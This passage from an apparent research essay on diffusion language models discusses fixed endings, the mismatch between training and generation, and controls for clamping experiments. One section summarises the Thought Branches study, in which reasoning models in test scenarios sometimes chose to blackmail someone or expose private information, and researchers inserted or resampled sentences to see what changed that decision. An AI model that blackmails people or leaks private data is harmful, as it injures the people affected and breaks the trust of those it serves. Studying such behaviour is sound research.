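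The ending can also affect distant text indirectly. If any-order decoding fills in the text backwards from the ending, the model may write each paragraph to suit only the one after it. The opening would then change with the ending even if no prediction had used information from more than a paragraph away. Local steps like these can produce a coherent story without a plan of the whole. Block decoding prevents such a chain from running across blocks, so if the opening still changes with the ending, the ending must have influenced it directly.

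### Real futures and generated futures

Even strong long-range effects of a fixed ending may overstate what a model does without one. *Conditional Inference Mismatch in Structured Diffusion Language Models* explains the difference in terms of uncertainty. Let $F$ be the later text, $c$ the text so far, and $x^i$ the next token to predict. On average, knowing the real later text can only lower the uncertainty (entropy) about that token:

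$$H(x^i\mid c)-H(x^i\mid c,F)=I(x^i;F\mid c)\ge 0.$$

The right-hand side is the mutual information between the token and the later text. Random masking often trains the model with some real later tokens visible, which makes the prediction easier. In an ordinary run, the model has only the prompt and must in effect average over every possible continuation:

$$p(x^i\mid c)=\sum_F p(F\mid c)\,p(x^i\mid c,F).$$

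The number of continuations grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can compute this sum for a real text. Denoising approximates it by committing some later tokens and conditioning on them. According to the paper, this can amplify uncertainty when the model generated those later tokens itself.

Suppose a story begins "The letter was from her", and the next word is equally likely to be "brother" or "sister". If a user has fixed a later sentence that calls the sender "he", that text justifies a confident prediction of "brother". The network becomes just as confident if the sampler guessed the "he", even though the guess adds no information about the story. Either guess is harmless in a story, but in a calculation, a wrong answer guessed early can distort the reasoning in the same way. If the sampler has called the sender both "he" and "she", the canvas no longer resembles real text,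 and the next prediction may become less certain.

Making training more like ordinary generation may leave models less suited to fixed endings. The paper proposes masking later positions more often in training, so that the model more often predicts them from a clean beginning, and this partly reduced the extra uncertainty. *Blockwise SFT for Diffusion Language Models* (2025) likewise argues against fine-tuning with later tokens visible, because they let the model take shortcuts that are unavailable in block decoding. In *Reducing Pretraining-Generation Mismatch in Diffusion Language Models*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the beginning of each text intact and trained the model to restore the rest, which improved reasoning and coding. On a test of restoring text, this training did better than ordinary diffusion training when they masked little of the beginning, but worse when they masked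 more. They did not test fixed endings, but a canvas with an ending and no beginning is an extreme case of this.

### The model's own text and foreign text

A failure to adapt is also ambiguous, because the fixed text may be something the model would rarely write. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied this in autoregressive reasoning models. In scenarios where a model might decide to blackmail someone or expose private information, they inserted sentences into its reasoning that expressed thoughts such as doubt or ethical concerns. Some sentences were handwritten or taken from another model, and others came from a different run of the same model. For comparison, they sampled replacements from the model at the same point and kept those with the intended meaning.

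The resampled sentences changed the final decision far more than the other insertions did, in some cases eliminating blackmail entirely. The effects of the other insertions clustered near zero, but the models did not always ignore foreign text. The table shows how often an insertion had no visible effect on the reasoning around it and how often it changed the immediate plan.

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail, no effect | Blackmail, plan changed | Exposure, no effect | Exposure, plan changed |
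|---|---|---|---|---|
| From another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Same model, another run | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

The models ignored the foreign insertions about two to three times as often as the resampled ones. Most foreign insertions still changed the next few lines, but their influence faded before the final decision. Sentences from the same model's other runs had no more influence than handwritten ones, so a sentence's influence depends on whether the model would plausibly write it in that context.

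It is unknown whether this carries over to diffusion models. A clamped sentence stays in place and has to influence the text before it, whereas an autoregressive model can contradict an inserted sentence and continue. But endings written by users are usually foreign text, as are the planted wrong answers and unrelated plans in many experiments. A matching control would generate a complete draft with block decoding, then regenerate the text before three kinds of ending.

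| Fixed ending | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| The last sentence of the draft itself | Whether the new text supports the ending better than the original text did |
| The last sentence of another draft for the same prompt | Whether the earlier text changes with the goal when both endings are typical of the model |
| A sentence by another author with similar length and content | Whether adaptation weakens because the wording is foreign |

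For an ideal model, the first comparison should show no difference. A draft has ending $a$ and earlier text $x_R$ with probability $p(x_R,a)$, and replacing $x_R$ with a correct sample from $p(x_R\mid a)$ leaves that distribution unchanged. If the regenerated text supports the ending better than the original did, the model prepares more thoroughly for an ending already on the canvas than it does when writing freely. The difference would indicate how much a clamping experiment overstates the preparation in an unforced run.

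The ending from another draft must go onto a canvas that holds nothing else from the first draft. Otherwise it appears in a different context, and the results of Macar and colleagues suggest that the model may then treat its own sentence much like one written by someone else. The experimenter should also record the probability the model assigns to the foreign ending given the prompt alone. An ending can be improbable because it describes an unlikely event or merely because its wording is unusual, and only the second kind isolates the effect of foreign wording.
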